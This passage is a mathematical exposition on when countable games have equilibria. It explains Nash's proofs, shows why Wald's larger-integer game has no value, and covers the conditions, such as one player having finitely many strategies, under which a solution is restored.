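# Existence of equilibria in countable games: Wald's larger-integer game and the conditions that restore a solution

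## What is an equilibrium, and why does every finite game have one?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Its central concept is the equilibrium, a choice of strategy for each player such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In 1950 John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium, provided the players may choose their strategies at random. A game with infinitely many strategies may have no equilibrium. The best-known example, as Capraro and Scarsini note in *Existence of equilibria in countable games* (2018), is Abraham Wald's 1945 game, in which two players each name a positive integer and the larger integer wins.

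Wald's game is countable, meaning that one can list each player's strategies as a first, a second, a third and so on. Countable games are the smallest games beyond the finite ones, and the conditions that give them equilibria mostly make up for the loss of some property that holds automatically in Nash's proof because the game is finite.

### Games and mixed strategies

A game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of strategies the players might choose. The players choose at the same time, and each wants a payoff as large as possible. In matching pennies, for instance, two players each lay down a coin with heads or tails showing. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match, and player 2 wins 1 from player 1 if they differ. Player 1's payoffs are these:

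| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 1 | −1 |
| Player 1: tails | −1 | 1 |

Player 2's payoffs are the same numbers with the signs reversed, so the payoffs always add up to zero. A two-player game with this property is called a zero-sum game, and one table describes it completely.

Games with many moves, such as chess and poker, can be modeled as a single simultaneous choice by each player. John von Neumann showed how in the 1928 paper that founded the subject, and Kjeldsen (2001) retraces his steps in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*. Von Neumann began with a game as a series of events, each with finitely many possible outcomes, some depending on chance and others on a player's free decision. He then defined a strategy as a complete plan that fixes in advance what the player will do in every situation that could arise. Once each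 player has picked a strategy, only the chance events remain undecided, and von Neumann replaced these with their average effect on the payoffs. Each player then makes one choice from a finite list, without knowing the other players' choices.

Matching pennies has no stable pair of choices. If the coins match, player 2 would rather have turned the other side up, and if they differ, player 1 would. The way out is to let players randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's strategies, and the original strategies then go by the name of pure strategies. (A pure strategy is also a mixed strategy, one that puts probability 1 on a single item.) Suppose player 1 shows heads with probability $p$ and player 2 shows heads with probability $q$, independently. Player 1's expected payoff, meaning the average over all outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is then

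$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) - p(1-q) - (1-p)q = (2p-1)(2q-1).$$

For a finite game in general, write $\sigma$ for a list of mixed strategies, one for each player, and $\sigma_j(s_j)$ for the probability that player $j$ gives to the pure strategy $s_j$. Player $i$'s expected payoff is a sum over all combinations $s$ of pure strategies:

$$u_i(\sigma) = \sum_{s} \Big( \prod_j \sigma_j(s_j) \Big)\, u_i(s).$$

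The mixed extension of a game is the new game in which players choose mixed strategies and receive expected payoffs.

In this formula, if the other players' strategies stay fixed, a player's expected payoff from a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs from the pure strategies, weighted by their probabilities. An average never exceeds its largest term. So if no pure strategy would improve a player's payoff, no mixed strategy would either, and we only need to check pure strategies.

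### Best responses, equilibria and values

A best response to the other players' strategies is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against them. An equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others.

The only equilibrium in matching pennies is (0.5, 0.5), where both players choose heads and tails with equal probability. If $q = 0.5$, the expected payoff $(2p-1)(2q-1)$ is 0 whatever player 1 does, so every strategy of player 1 is a best response, and the same holds with the roles exchanged. If player 2 favoured heads even slightly, player 1's only best response would be to play heads for certain. Player 2 would then want to play tails for certain, so favouring heads can't be part of an equilibrium. At the equilibrium, neither player has a positive reason to toss a fair coin, because every strategy gives the same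 expected payoff. The even odds matter only because the opponent could exploit any others.

An ε-equilibrium is a weaker notion: a choice of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. If player 1 shows heads with probability 0.55 while player 2 plays (0.5, 0.5), player 1 cannot gain anything by changing, but player 2 could gain 0.1 by switching to tails, so the pair is a 0.1-equilibrium.

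For zero-sum games there is a second way to approach a solution, through what each player can secure alone. The lower value is the most player 1 can guarantee, and the upper value is the least to which player 2 can hold player 1. With $u$ for player 1's expected payoff,

$$\text{lower value} = \sup_{\sigma_1} \inf_{\sigma_2} u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2), \qquad \text{upper value} = \inf_{\sigma_2} \sup_{\sigma_1} u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

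Here sup and inf mean the least upper bound and the greatest lower bound, which take the place of the maximum and minimum when no strategy reaches them. Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, explains the lower and upper values by the order in which the players commit. The lower value is what player 1 can expect after committing first to a mixed strategy, when player 2 then learns that strategy but not which pure strategy it will produce. The upper value is what player 1 can expect when player 2 commits first instead. Committing first is never an advantage in a zero-sum game, so the lower value cannot exceed the upper.

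If the lower and upper values are equal, their common value is the value of the game, whether or not any strategy attains it. With pure strategies, matching pennies has lower value −1 and upper value 1, because whoever moves second wins. With mixed strategies, if player 1 commits to heads with probability $p$, player 2 can reduce player 1's expected payoff to $-|2p-1|$. Player 1 does best with $p = 0.5$, which guarantees 0. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 in the same way, so the value is 0 and moving second, knowing the opponent's mixed strategy, no longer gives an advantage.

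A zero-sum game has a value exactly when it has an ε-equilibrium for every ε greater than 0. Suppose the value is $v$. Player 1 has a strategy that guarantees at least $v - ε/2$, and player 2 has one that concedes at most $v + ε/2$. If they play these strategies, the payoff lies between these bounds, and neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. Conversely, take an ε-equilibrium with payoff $w$. Player 1 can get at most $w + ε$ against player 2's strategy, and player 2 can push the payoff no lower than $w - ε$ against player 1's. The upper and lower values therefore differ by at most 2ε, so they are equal if an ε-equilibrium exists for every ε. A zero-sum game has an exact equilibrium when it has a value and each player has a strategy that guarantees it.

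### The theorems of von Neumann and Nash

Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers the finite zero-sum case. In every finite two-player zero-sum game, the mixed extension has a value, and both players have mixed strategies that attain it:

$$\max_{\sigma_1} \min_{\sigma_2} u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2) = \min_{\sigma_2} \max_{\sigma_1} u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

Von Neumann's proof, in Kjeldsen's reconstruction, reduces the problem step by step to one in which each player controls a single number from an interval. For each number $x$ that player 1 might choose, player 2's best replies form a closed interval. For each of those replies, player 1's best replies also form a closed interval. Taken together, player 1's best replies to all of those replies form an interval, and von Neumann showed that some $x$ lies in the interval it produces. This means that $x$ and some reply $y$ are best replies to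 each other, so they form an equilibrium. Today this would be recognized as a fixed-point argument, but Kjeldsen points out that von Neumann never mentioned fixed points in 1928. He made the connection in a 1937 paper on an expanding economy.

*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) extended the minimax theorem to any finite number of players and to payoffs that need not add up to zero. The proof maps each choice of strategies $\sigma$ to the set of all choices that "counter" it, meaning that each player's new strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies in $\sigma$. This set is convex (it contains every mixture of any two of its members), because a mixture of two best replies is again a best reply. Since payoffs are continuous, the limit of a sequence of best replies is a best reply to the limit. A theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941 then implies that some $\sigma$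 belongs to its own set, so every player in that $\sigma$ is already using a best reply.

Outside zero-sum games, an equilibrium is a weaker kind of solution. All equilibria of a zero-sum game give the same expected payoffs, but Nash warned that this need not hold in general. In one of his later examples, two players each choose between two strategies. Both receive 1 if both pick their first strategy, and both receive 0 otherwise. Both picking the first is an equilibrium that pays 1, and both picking the second is an equilibrium that pays 0, since in either case neither player can gain by switching alone.

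### Nash's second proof, step by step

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, replaced the argument with one he regarded as a considerable improvement. It avoids sets of best replies and needs only Brouwer's older fixed-point theorem.

A mixed strategy for a player with $m$ pure strategies is a list of $m$ nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. These lists form a simplex, which is a line segment for two pure strategies, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four. A choice of one mixed strategy for each player is a point in the product of their simplices. For matching pennies, this product is a square with coordinates $p$ and $q$.

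Nash first measured how much each pure strategy would improve on current play. Let $u_i(a,\sigma)$ be player $i$'s expected payoff after switching to the pure strategy $a$ while the others keep to $\sigma$. The gain of $a$ is

$$g_i(a,\sigma) = \max\big(0,\; u_i(a,\sigma) - u_i(\sigma)\big),$$

so a strategy that would do no better than current play has gain 0. He then added each gain to the probability of the strategy concerned, and divided by the new total so that the probabilities again sum to 1:

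$$\sigma_i'(a) = \frac{\sigma_i(a) + g_i(a,\sigma)}{1 + \sum_b g_i(b,\sigma)}.$$

The denominator is at least 1, so the division is always possible, and the result is again a list of mixed strategies. The map from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$ is continuous, so a small change in the probabilities makes only a small change in the result.

By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set in a finite-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point, a point that the map sends to itself. For example, if a continuous function $f$ maps the interval $[0, 1]$ to itself, then $f(x) - x$ is at least 0 at the left end and at most 0 at the right end, so it equals 0 somewhere in the interval.

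The theorem is harder to prove in higher dimensions. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (Lyu and Li, 2026) gives the full proof of Nash's theorem, including this step, in 4,768 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For a simplex, the proof lays a grid over the set and labels each grid point with a coordinate that the map does not decrease. Such a coordinate always exists because the coordinates sum to 1 both before and after the map is applied. On every grid, a combinatorial theorem of Herbert Scarf then gives a small cluster of points whose labels include every coordinate that is not close to 0 there. As the grid gets finer, the clusters shrink, and a subsequence of them converges to a point $z$. By continuity, the map decreases none of the labelled coordinates of $z$. Those coordinates already sum to 1, so none of them can increase either, and $z$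 is a fixed point. An extra step extends the result to products of simplices.

It remains to show that a fixed point of Nash's map is an equilibrium. Take a fixed point $\sigma$ and any player $i$. The player's expected payoff is an average over the pure strategies played with positive probability, so the least profitable of these, say $a$, does no better than the average. Its gain is therefore 0, and the map divides its probability $\sigma_i(a)$ by 1 plus the sum of all the player's gains. Since the map leaves $\sigma$ unchanged and $\sigma_i(a)$ is positive, that sum must be 0. Gains are never negative, so each of them is 0. No pure strategy would improve player $i$'s payoff, so no mixed strategy would either. This holds for every player, so $\sigma$ is an equilibrium. Conversely, all gains are 0 at an equilibrium, so the map leaves it unchanged.

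### One step with numbers

Suppose that in matching pennies player 1 plays (0.5, 0.5) and player 2 plays (0.7, 0.3). Player 1's expected payoff is 0. Heads would give 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and tails would give −0.4, so the gain is 0.4 on heads and 0 on tails. The new probability of heads is (0.5 + 0.4)/1.4, about 0.643, and that of tails is 0.5/1.4, about 0.357. Tails, the least profitable strategy in use, has no gain, so dividing by 1.4 lowers its probability, and the pair is therefore not a fixed point. Player 2 faces an evenly mixed opponent, so has no gains and stays at (0.7, 0.3).

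Repeating the step does not lead to the equilibrium. After the second step player 1 shows heads with probability 0.722 and player 2 is back at 0.5. Player 2 then has a reason to favour tails and does so in the next step, which draws player 1 away from heads. After every second step, one player is at even odds and the other has a gap $d$ between the probabilities of heads and tails. The gap starts at 0.4, then becomes 0.444 and 0.471. Every two steps change $d$ to $2d/(1+2d)$, so the gap approaches 0.5 from any starting value above 0. The players end up circling the equilibrium through eight positions, with the probability of heads swinging between about 0.25 and 0.75. Becker, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamics of the Nash Map*, found three types of behaviour in games with two players and two strategies each, with matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma in different classes.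 Kitchens (2008), in *The dynamics of 2 by 2 games*, describes the motion in the matching-pennies class as elliptic.

The map proves that an equilibrium exists but does not show how to find it. To solve a simplified three-player poker game, Nash instead eliminated inferior strategies by hand until a few unknown probabilities remained, then solved the equations for those. In the game's only equilibrium, the first player opens on a high card with probability $(21-\sqrt{321})/10$, about 0.308.

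Symmetry sometimes reveals an equilibrium without any calculation of payoffs. In the same paper, Nash showed that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all the game's symmetries. His map sends symmetric points to symmetric points, so Brouwer's theorem applies to the set of symmetric points alone. Matching pennies, for example, is unchanged if both players swap the names of heads and tails. The only mixed strategies that this swap leaves unchanged put probability 0.5 on each side, so they form an equilibrium.

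### Where the proof uses finiteness

Lyu and Li's basic definition of a game requires only players, each with at least one strategy; they add finiteness as a separate assumption. Nash's theorem depends on finiteness at several points, some of which are much easier to repair than others.

Brouwer's theorem needs a compact set, one in which every sequence has a subsequence converging to a point of the set. In a finite-dimensional space, every closed and bounded set is compact, including a finite product of simplices. Compactness allowed the shrinking clusters to close in on a point. With countably many pure strategies, a mixed strategy is an infinite list of probabilities. If the distance between two lists is the sum of the absolute differences of their entries, the set of mixed strategies is still closed and bounded, but it is not compact. The pure strategies 1, 2, 3 and so on all lie at distance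 2 from one another, so no subsequence of them converges. Along this sequence, the probability of each individual strategy eventually becomes 0 and stays there, while the total remains 1, so the entry-by-entry limit is a list of zeros, which is not a mixed strategy.

In a finite game, the expected payoff is always continuous because it is a polynomial in finitely many probabilities. In a countable game, it is an infinite series. If the payoffs are bounded, it is still continuous under the distance just described, since a small total change in the probabilities changes the average only slightly. One can make the strategy set compact by using a looser notion of closeness and adding limit points, but the expected payoff may then no longer be continuous. A finite game has both a compact strategy set and a continuous expected payoff, and the existence theorems that Debreu, Fan and Glicksberg published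 in 1952 assume both.

A best reply exists in a finite game because a finite list of numbers has a largest member. Nash's 1950 proof relies on this directly, since the set of countering choices would be empty if a player had no best reply. The minimax theorem also relies on it wherever it uses a maximum instead of a supremum. An infinite list may have no largest member, so even a one-player game can lack a best reply. Suppose strategy $n$ gives a payoff of $1 - 1/n$ for each positive integer $n$. Every strategy, pure or mixed, then has an expected payoff below 1, and some pure strategy does better. The game therefore has no equilibrium, although it has an ε-equilibrium for every ε above 0.

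The last use of finiteness is in the denominator of the 1951 map, where the gains must have a finite sum. If a player currently receives 0 and would receive 1 from each of infinitely many other strategies, the gains have an infinite sum, and no rescaling brings the total back to 1. Multiplying the gain of the $n$-th strategy by $1/2^n$ before adding it makes the sum finite when payoffs are bounded. The argument about the least profitable strategy still works, because at least one of the countably many strategies in use has a payoff no greater than their average. A fixed point of the altered map would therefore still be an equilibrium. The altered map is also continuous, so in a countable game with bounded payoffs, the only part of Nash's second proof that fails is the appeal to Brouwer's theorem, because the set of mixed-strategy profiles is not compact.

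## Why does the game of naming the larger integer have no equilibrium?

Wald published the larger-integer game in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 1945, in a paper called *Generalization of a theorem by v. Neumann concerning zero sum two person games*. Von Neumann had proved the minimax theorem for finite games, and Wald wanted a version for players with infinitely many strategies. He found one for bounded games in which one player has only finitely many pure strategies, and Dulmage and Peck (1956) started from this result in *Certain Infinite Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*. When both players have infinitely many strategies, a value may not exist. Wald's example of this is at the end of the first section of his paper, according to *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026).

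Wald was interested in infinite games because of his main work, in statistics. A statistician must choose a decision rule without knowing which probability distribution produced the data, much like a player whose opponent picks the distribution. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) proved several theorems about zero-sum games and then applied them to such decisions. The set of possible distributions is often not compact. One of his examples is the family of all normal distributions with variance 1, whose mean can be any number, however large.

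Others had already noticed that the minimax theorem has limits. Jean Ville extended it in 1938 to continuous payoffs on an interval, and Dresher and McKinsey (1948), in *Ville's Example of a Game Without a Strategic Saddle-Point*, confirmed that Ville was right to qualify it. According to *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, the early positive results, including Wald's 1945 paper, continued until 1957, when Sion and Wolfe presented a game on the unit square that has no value.

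### The game

Each player names a positive integer. The player with the larger integer wins 1 from the other, and equal integers tie at 0. If player 1 names $m$ and player 2 names $n$, player 1's payoff is

$$u(m,n) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m > n,\\ 0 & \text{if } m = n,\\ -1 & \text{if } m < n. \end{cases}$$

The payoff table has infinitely many rows and columns, and its top left corner looks like this:

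| | Player 2: 1 | Player 2: 2 | Player 2: 3 | Player 2: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Player 1: 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Player 1: 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Player 1: 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The integers that players may name vary by author. Capraro (2011), in *Solution of Wald's Game Using Loadings and Allowed Strategies*, lets the players start from 0, and Capraro and Scarsini also allow negative integers. Neither change creates an equilibrium, because the problem comes entirely from the large integers. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) still uses a variant of the game as an example with no equilibrium in countably additive strategies.

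Naming $n+1$ is never worse than naming $n$, and it is better if the opponent names $n$ or $n+1$. Always having a better strategy does not by itself rule out an approximate equilibrium. In the one-player game where strategy $n$ pays $1 - 1/n$, each strategy is also worse than the next, yet there is an ε-equilibrium for every ε above 0. In Wald's game, however, an integer's payoff depends on the opponent's integer, and the opponent can also name a higher one.

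### The lower and upper values

Suppose player 1 commits to a mixed strategy that names $n$ with probability $p_n$, and player 2 knows these probabilities but not the integer they will produce. Let

$$T_m = p_m + p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \cdots$$

be the probability that player 1's integer is $m$ or larger. If player 2 names $m$, player 1 wins with probability $T_{m+1}$ and loses with probability $1 - T_m$, so player 1's expected payoff is

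$$T_{m+1} - (1 - T_m) = -1 + T_m + T_{m+1}.$$

As $m$ grows, $T_m$ shrinks to 0, so player 2 can push player 1's payoff as close to −1 as desired by naming a large enough integer. This holds for every mixed strategy of player 1, so the lower value is −1. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, player 1 can push the payoff as close to +1 as desired against any mixed strategy of player 2, so the upper value is +1.

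The proof uses countable additivity in one place, where $T_m$ shrinks to 0. The events "player 1 names 1", "player 1 names 2" and so on are disjoint and cover every possibility. For a countably additive probability, their chances must add up to 1:

$$p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + \cdots = 1.$$

The sum of the first $m-1$ terms therefore approaches 1, and the remainder, $T_m$, approaches 0. Without countable additivity, $T_m$ need not approach 0. A finitely additive probability can give every single integer probability 0 and the set of all integers probability 1. Then $T_m$ equals 1 for every $m$, and player 2 would lose with probability 1 whatever integer they named.

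With countable additivity, a player who commits first can guarantee only the worst payoff in the table. Holzman scores a win for player 1 as 1 and a win for player 2 as 0, gets a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 1, and points out that no gap could be larger. The gap is the same in pure strategies, since whoever moves second can always name the next integer. Randomising therefore does not narrow the gap in Wald's game, whereas it closes the gap in matching pennies, which also spans the full range of payoffs in pure strategies, from −1 to 1.

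### An example with numbers

Suppose player 1 tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads, and names the number of tosses. Each positive integer $n$ then has probability $2^{-n}$. Player 1's integer is 11 or larger only if the first ten tosses all land tails, which has probability $2^{-10}$. If player 2 names 11, they therefore win with probability $1 - 2^{-10}$, or 1,023 times in 1,024. A tie and a loss each have probability $2^{-11}$, so player 2's expected payoff is about 0.9985.

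Naming $m$ against this strategy gives player 2 an expected payoff of $1 - 3/2^m$. The payoffs for naming 1, 2, 3 and 4 are −0.5, 0.25, 0.625 and 0.8125. They keep rising towards 1 without reaching it, so player 2 has no best reply. If there were a largest integer that player 1 might name, any integer above it would be a best reply, because it would be certain to win.

Player 1 might try to counter this by making large integers more likely. Suppose $p_n = 1/(n(n+1))$, so that the chance of an integer of at least $m$ is $1/m$. This chance falls so slowly that the average of player 1's integers is infinite. Player 2 now has to name 1,024, instead of 11, to win with probability $1 - 2^{-10}$. If the chance of an integer of at least $m$ is $1/(1 + \log_2 m)$, player 2 has to name $2^{1023}$, which has 308 digits, to win with the same probability. Naming such a large integer does not reduce player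 2's payoff. Although no single integer does well against every mixed strategy, player 2 only needs one that does well against the strategy player 1 has chosen.

### How far the game is from having an equilibrium

In an equilibrium, neither player could gain by switching strategies. But each player can get a payoff arbitrarily close to 1 by switching, whatever the other does, so both would already have to be receiving 1. Their payoffs would then add up to 2, which is impossible because the payoffs in a zero-sum game add up to 0.

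The same argument rules out approximate equilibria (ε-equilibria) for every ε below 1. Let $w$ be player 1's expected payoff under any pair of mixed strategies. By switching, player 1 can gain any amount below $1 - w$, and player 2, who receives $-w$, can gain any amount below $1 + w$. These bounds add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more, and for any ε below 1 some player can gain more than ε. When ε equals 1, there are many ε-equilibria. For instance, if both players name 7, they tie, and either could gain 1 by naming 8, but neither could gain more. Since payoffs run from −1 to 1, even the best approximate equilibrium leaves a player able to gain half the range.

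The rule for ties does not affect the two values. Holzman awards ties to player 1 and calls the choice "immaterial". Suppose a tie gives player 1 any amount between −1 and 1, which may vary with the integer. If player 2 names $m$, player 1 does best when every tie counts as a win, and player 1's expected payoff is then $-1 + 2T_m$, which still tends to −1. Against the coin-tossing strategy, player 2 gets about 0.998 by naming 11 if player 1 wins ties and about 0.999 if player 2 wins them. Either player can make a tie very unlikely by choosing an integer that the opponent has little chance of naming. The gap between the values stays at 2 under any such rule, so there is still no ε-equilibrium with ε below 1.

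### What happens to Nash's proof

Nash's 1951 map divides by 1 plus the sum of a player's gains. In Wald's game that sum is infinite for at least one player, whatever pair of strategies the players use, so the map is never defined.

Let $w$ again be player 1's expected payoff. As $n$ grows, player 1's payoff from naming $n$ tends to 1, so the gain tends to $1 - w$. If $w$ is less than 1, all but finitely many gains exceed $(1-w)/2$, so their sum is infinite. Player 2's gains tend to $1 + w$, so their sum is infinite if $w$ is greater than −1. At least one of these conditions always holds, and usually both do. For example, suppose player 1 names 9 and player 2 names 4. Player 1 already wins for certain and has no gains. Player 2 would gain 1 by naming 9, and 2 by naming any of the infinitely many larger integers.

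Weighting the gain of the $n$-th strategy by $1/2^n$ makes the sums finite, but the altered map has no fixed point in Wald's game, because a fixed point would be an equilibrium. If both players use the coin-tossing strategy, their expected payoffs are 0, and the gain from naming $n$ is $1 - 3/2^n$ for every $n \ge 2$. The weighted gains add up to 0.25. One step of the altered map lowers the probability of naming 1 from 0.5 to 0.4, leaves the probability of naming 2 at 0.25, and raises every other probability. The probability of naming 3, for example, rises from 0.125 to 0.1625. Repeated steps cannot converge to a pair of mixed strategies, because the map is continuous and the limit would therefore be a fixed point.

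In a finite game, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, even if repeated steps don't lead to it. Wald's game lacks the compactness that the theorem requires, so players can keep shifting probability to larger integers without approaching a limiting strategy.

### Cutting the game off at a largest integer

One way to try to solve the game is to cut it off at some integer $n$, solve the finite game, and let $n$ grow. In the finite game, both players should name $n$. This guarantees each of them at least a tie, so the value is 0. Both players naming $n$ is the only equilibrium, because any strategy that sometimes names a smaller integer loses on average to an opponent who always names $n$.

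The values of these finite games are all 0, but their equilibria, $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$, $(3,3)$ and so on, do not converge to a pair of strategies. Each player's equilibrium strategies run through the pure strategies in order, and the entry-by-entry limit of that sequence is a list of zeros, which is not a probability distribution. The pairs also do not become better approximations to an equilibrium of the full game, because either player can gain 1 by naming $n+1$, however large $n$ is. In the one-player game that pays $1 - 1/n$, by contrast, the best strategy under a cut-off at $n$ becomes nearly optimal as the cut-off rises, because the player can gain less than $1/n$ by switching to another strategy.

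The value of 0 depends on both players having the same cut-off. If player 1 may name integers up to 1,000 and player 2 up to 1,001, player 2 names 1,001 and wins every time. Giving player 1 the higher cut-off reverses the result. As the cut-offs grow, the values of the finite games can therefore stay at −1, at 0 or at +1, or switch among the three forever, depending only on who has the higher cut-off. Khan and colleagues get the same three payoffs from limits of finite approximations to the game. They interpret 0 as the payoff when the two players are equally good at naming large integers, and −1 and +1 as the payoffs when one player is better.

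Limiting only one player does not help either. By Wald's positive theorem, the game then has a value, but it is −1 if the limit applies to player 1 and +1 if it applies to player 2. These are the lower and upper values of the full game, and raising the limit changes neither, because the other player can always go above it. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* reports discrepancies in a different game without a value, and urges great care in using finite approximations to analyse infinite games.

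### A value that no strategy attains

Infinite games can also lack an equilibrium for a much milder reason. Holzman describes an infinite version of matching pennies in which each player names a positive integer and player 1 wins only if the integers match. Let player 1 receive 1 from player 2 for a win and 0 otherwise.

To be hard to guess, player 2 can choose each integer from 1 to $N$ with equal probability, so that no guess succeeds with probability greater than $1/N$. Since $N$ can be as large as player 2 likes, the upper value is 0. The payoff is never negative, so the lower value is also 0, and the game has value 0.

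Player 1 can guarantee this value with any strategy. Player 2 has no strategy that concedes 0. The probabilities in a countably additive strategy add up to 1, so at least one integer $k$ has positive probability $p_k$, and player 1 receives $p_k$ on average by always naming it. To concede nothing, player 2 would have to give every integer probability 0. Under countable additivity, player 2 cannot choose evenly among all the integers, because infinitely many equal probabilities add up to 0 or infinity.

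An equilibrium of a zero-sum game requires each player to have a strategy that guarantees the value, so this game has none. But it has an ε-equilibrium for every ε above 0. If player 2 chooses evenly among the integers from 1 to 100 and player 1 names 1, player 1 receives 0.01 on average and cannot do better. Player 2 could gain at most 0.01 by switching strategies, for example by always naming 2, so the pair is a 0.01-equilibrium. For most purposes this solves the game, since player 2 can hold player 1's expected payoff as close to 0 as required. Wald's game has no comparable solution, because there is no payoff that both players can secure, even approximately.

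Dulmage and Peck arrived at such games by studying hide and seek. The hider picks a cell in an infinite table of amounts, the seeker picks a row or a column, and the hider pays the amount in the cell if the seeker's line contains it. They considered the game "dull" when the amounts are bounded, because its value is then 0. If no amount exceeds $B$, the hider can choose with equal probability among $N$ cells on the diagonal. Each row or column contains at most one of these cells, so the seeker expects at most $B/N$. If all the amounts are positive, the hider cannot reduce the expected payment to exactly 0, because some cell must have positive probability and the seeker can search its row.

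When player 2 chooses uniformly from 1 to $N$ in the integer-matching game, the probability of each integer tends to zero as $N$ grows, as it does in the equilibria of the cut-off games. The matching game and Wald's game have the same non-compact set of mixed strategies, but their payoffs differ. For large $N$, this uniform choice is nearly optimal for player 2 in the matching game but useless in Wald's, where player 1 is certain to win by naming $N+1$.

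Dulmage and Peck's theorem gives one condition under which escaping probability does no harm. Suppose the payoffs are bounded and, against each pure strategy of player 2, all but finitely many of player 1's pure strategies earn close to the lowest payoff player 1 could get. Then the game has a value, and player 1 has a strategy that guarantees it. The proof first restricts player 2 to finite sets of strategies, so that each restricted game has a value. It then takes nearly optimal strategies for player 1 in ever larger restricted games and passes to an entry-by-entry limit. The probabilities in the limit may add up to less than 1, because some probability may have moved to strategies ever further along the list. But those strategies earned close to the minimum anyway, so player 1 can reassign the missing probability to any strategies without doing worse.

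In the matching game, a very large integer almost certainly fails to match player 2's and gives player 1 the lowest payoff, 0, so the condition holds. In Wald's game, a large enough integer beats whatever player 2 has named and gives player 1 the highest payoff, +1, so the probability lost in the limit is exactly the probability that player 1 had placed on winning integers.

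## How much finiteness is enough to restore a solution?

In his 1945 paper, Wald proved that every bounded zero-sum game has a value if one player has only finitely many strategies. The other player's strategies need not be countable. Frenk, Kassay and Protassov (2002), in *On Borel Probability Measures and Noncooperative Game Theory*, state the theorem for an arbitrary set. They also point out that it is equivalent to a basic fact of geometry, that in a finite-dimensional space any point outside a closed convex set can be separated from it by a flat surface.

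### One player with finitely many strategies

Suppose player 2 has $m$ pure strategies. Each pure strategy $a$ of player 1 then amounts to a list of $m$ payoffs, one for each thing player 2 might do:

$$x_a = \big(u(a,1),\, u(a,2),\, \ldots,\, u(a,m)\big).$$

This list is a point in $m$-dimensional space. A mixed strategy of player 1 gives a weighted average of such points. If player 2 chooses among the $m$ strategies with probabilities $q = (q_1,\ldots,q_m)$, the expected payoff is $q \cdot x = q_1x_1 + \cdots + q_mx_m$.

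Let $K$ be the closed convex hull of the points $x_a$, which consists of all their weighted averages and all limits of those averages. Because payoffs are bounded, $K$ is a closed and bounded set in a finite-dimensional space, so it is compact. The smallest coordinate of a point is what player 1 gets if player 2 replies as well as possible. It varies continuously with the point, so it has a maximum over $K$:

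$$v = \max_{x \in K}\; \min_j\; x_j.$$

This $v$ is the lower value. Every mixed strategy of player 1 gives a point of $K$, so none guarantees more than $v$. Some mixed strategies give points as close as desired to the one where the maximum occurs, so player 1 can guarantee any amount below $v$.

It remains to find a strategy with which player 2 concedes no more than $v$. Let $Q$ be the set of points whose coordinates are all greater than $v$. This set is convex and has no point in common with $K$, so a hyperplane separates them. In other words, there are a nonzero list of numbers $q$ and a constant $c$ with

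$$q \cdot x \le c \le q \cdot y \quad \text{for all } x \in K \text{ and } y \in Q.$$

No $q_j$ can be negative, because then $q \cdot y$ would fall below $c$ as $y_j$ grew. Dividing $q$ and $c$ by the sum of the $q_j$ therefore turns $q$ into a list of probabilities. Points of $Q$ come arbitrarily close to $(v,\ldots,v)$, where $q \cdot y$ equals $v$, so $c$ is at most $v$. Hence $q \cdot x \le v$ for every $x$ in $K$. If player 2 plays $q$, player 1 cannot expect more than $v$ from any strategy, so the upper value is also $v$.

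The proof gives player 2, the finite player, a strategy that attains the value. Player 1 may have only strategies that come close to it, because the best point of $K$ may be a limit that no mixed strategy reaches. For example, let player 2 choose left or right, and let player 1 either name a positive integer $n$ or pass:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: name $n$ | $1 - 1/n$ | 0 |
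| Player 1: pass | 0 | 1 |

Here $K$ is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its best point is (0.5, 0.5), so the value is 0.5, and player 2 attains it by choosing left and right with equal probability. To guarantee 0.5, player 1 would need the corner (1, 0), which no integer provides. Naming 10 with probability 10/19 and passing otherwise guarantees 9/19, about 0.474. Naming 100 with probability 100/199 guarantees about 0.497, and larger integers bring the guarantee closer to 0.5 without reaching it.

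In this example, player 1 used only two pure strategies at a time, as many as player 2 has. Takahashi (1962), in *Stochastic Games with Infinitely Many Strategies*, showed for a wider class of games that the player with infinitely many strategies can come within any given ε of the value using no more pure strategies than the finite player has.

If player 2 also has infinitely many strategies, the lists $x_a$ are infinitely long. A separating hyperplane still exists in the space of bounded infinite lists, but it need not come from probabilities $q_1, q_2, q_3, \ldots$ that add up to 1. It cannot in the larger-integer game, because no countably additive strategy of player 2 holds player 1's expected payoff to anything near the lower value of −1.

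### Strategies that are almost the same

A player with infinitely many strategies may still have only finitely many that differ noticeably. Takahashi measures the difference between two strategies by the most it can matter. For two strategies $b$ and $b'$ of player 2, the intrinsic distance is

$$d(b,b') = \sup_a \,\big|u(a,b) - u(a,b')\big|,$$

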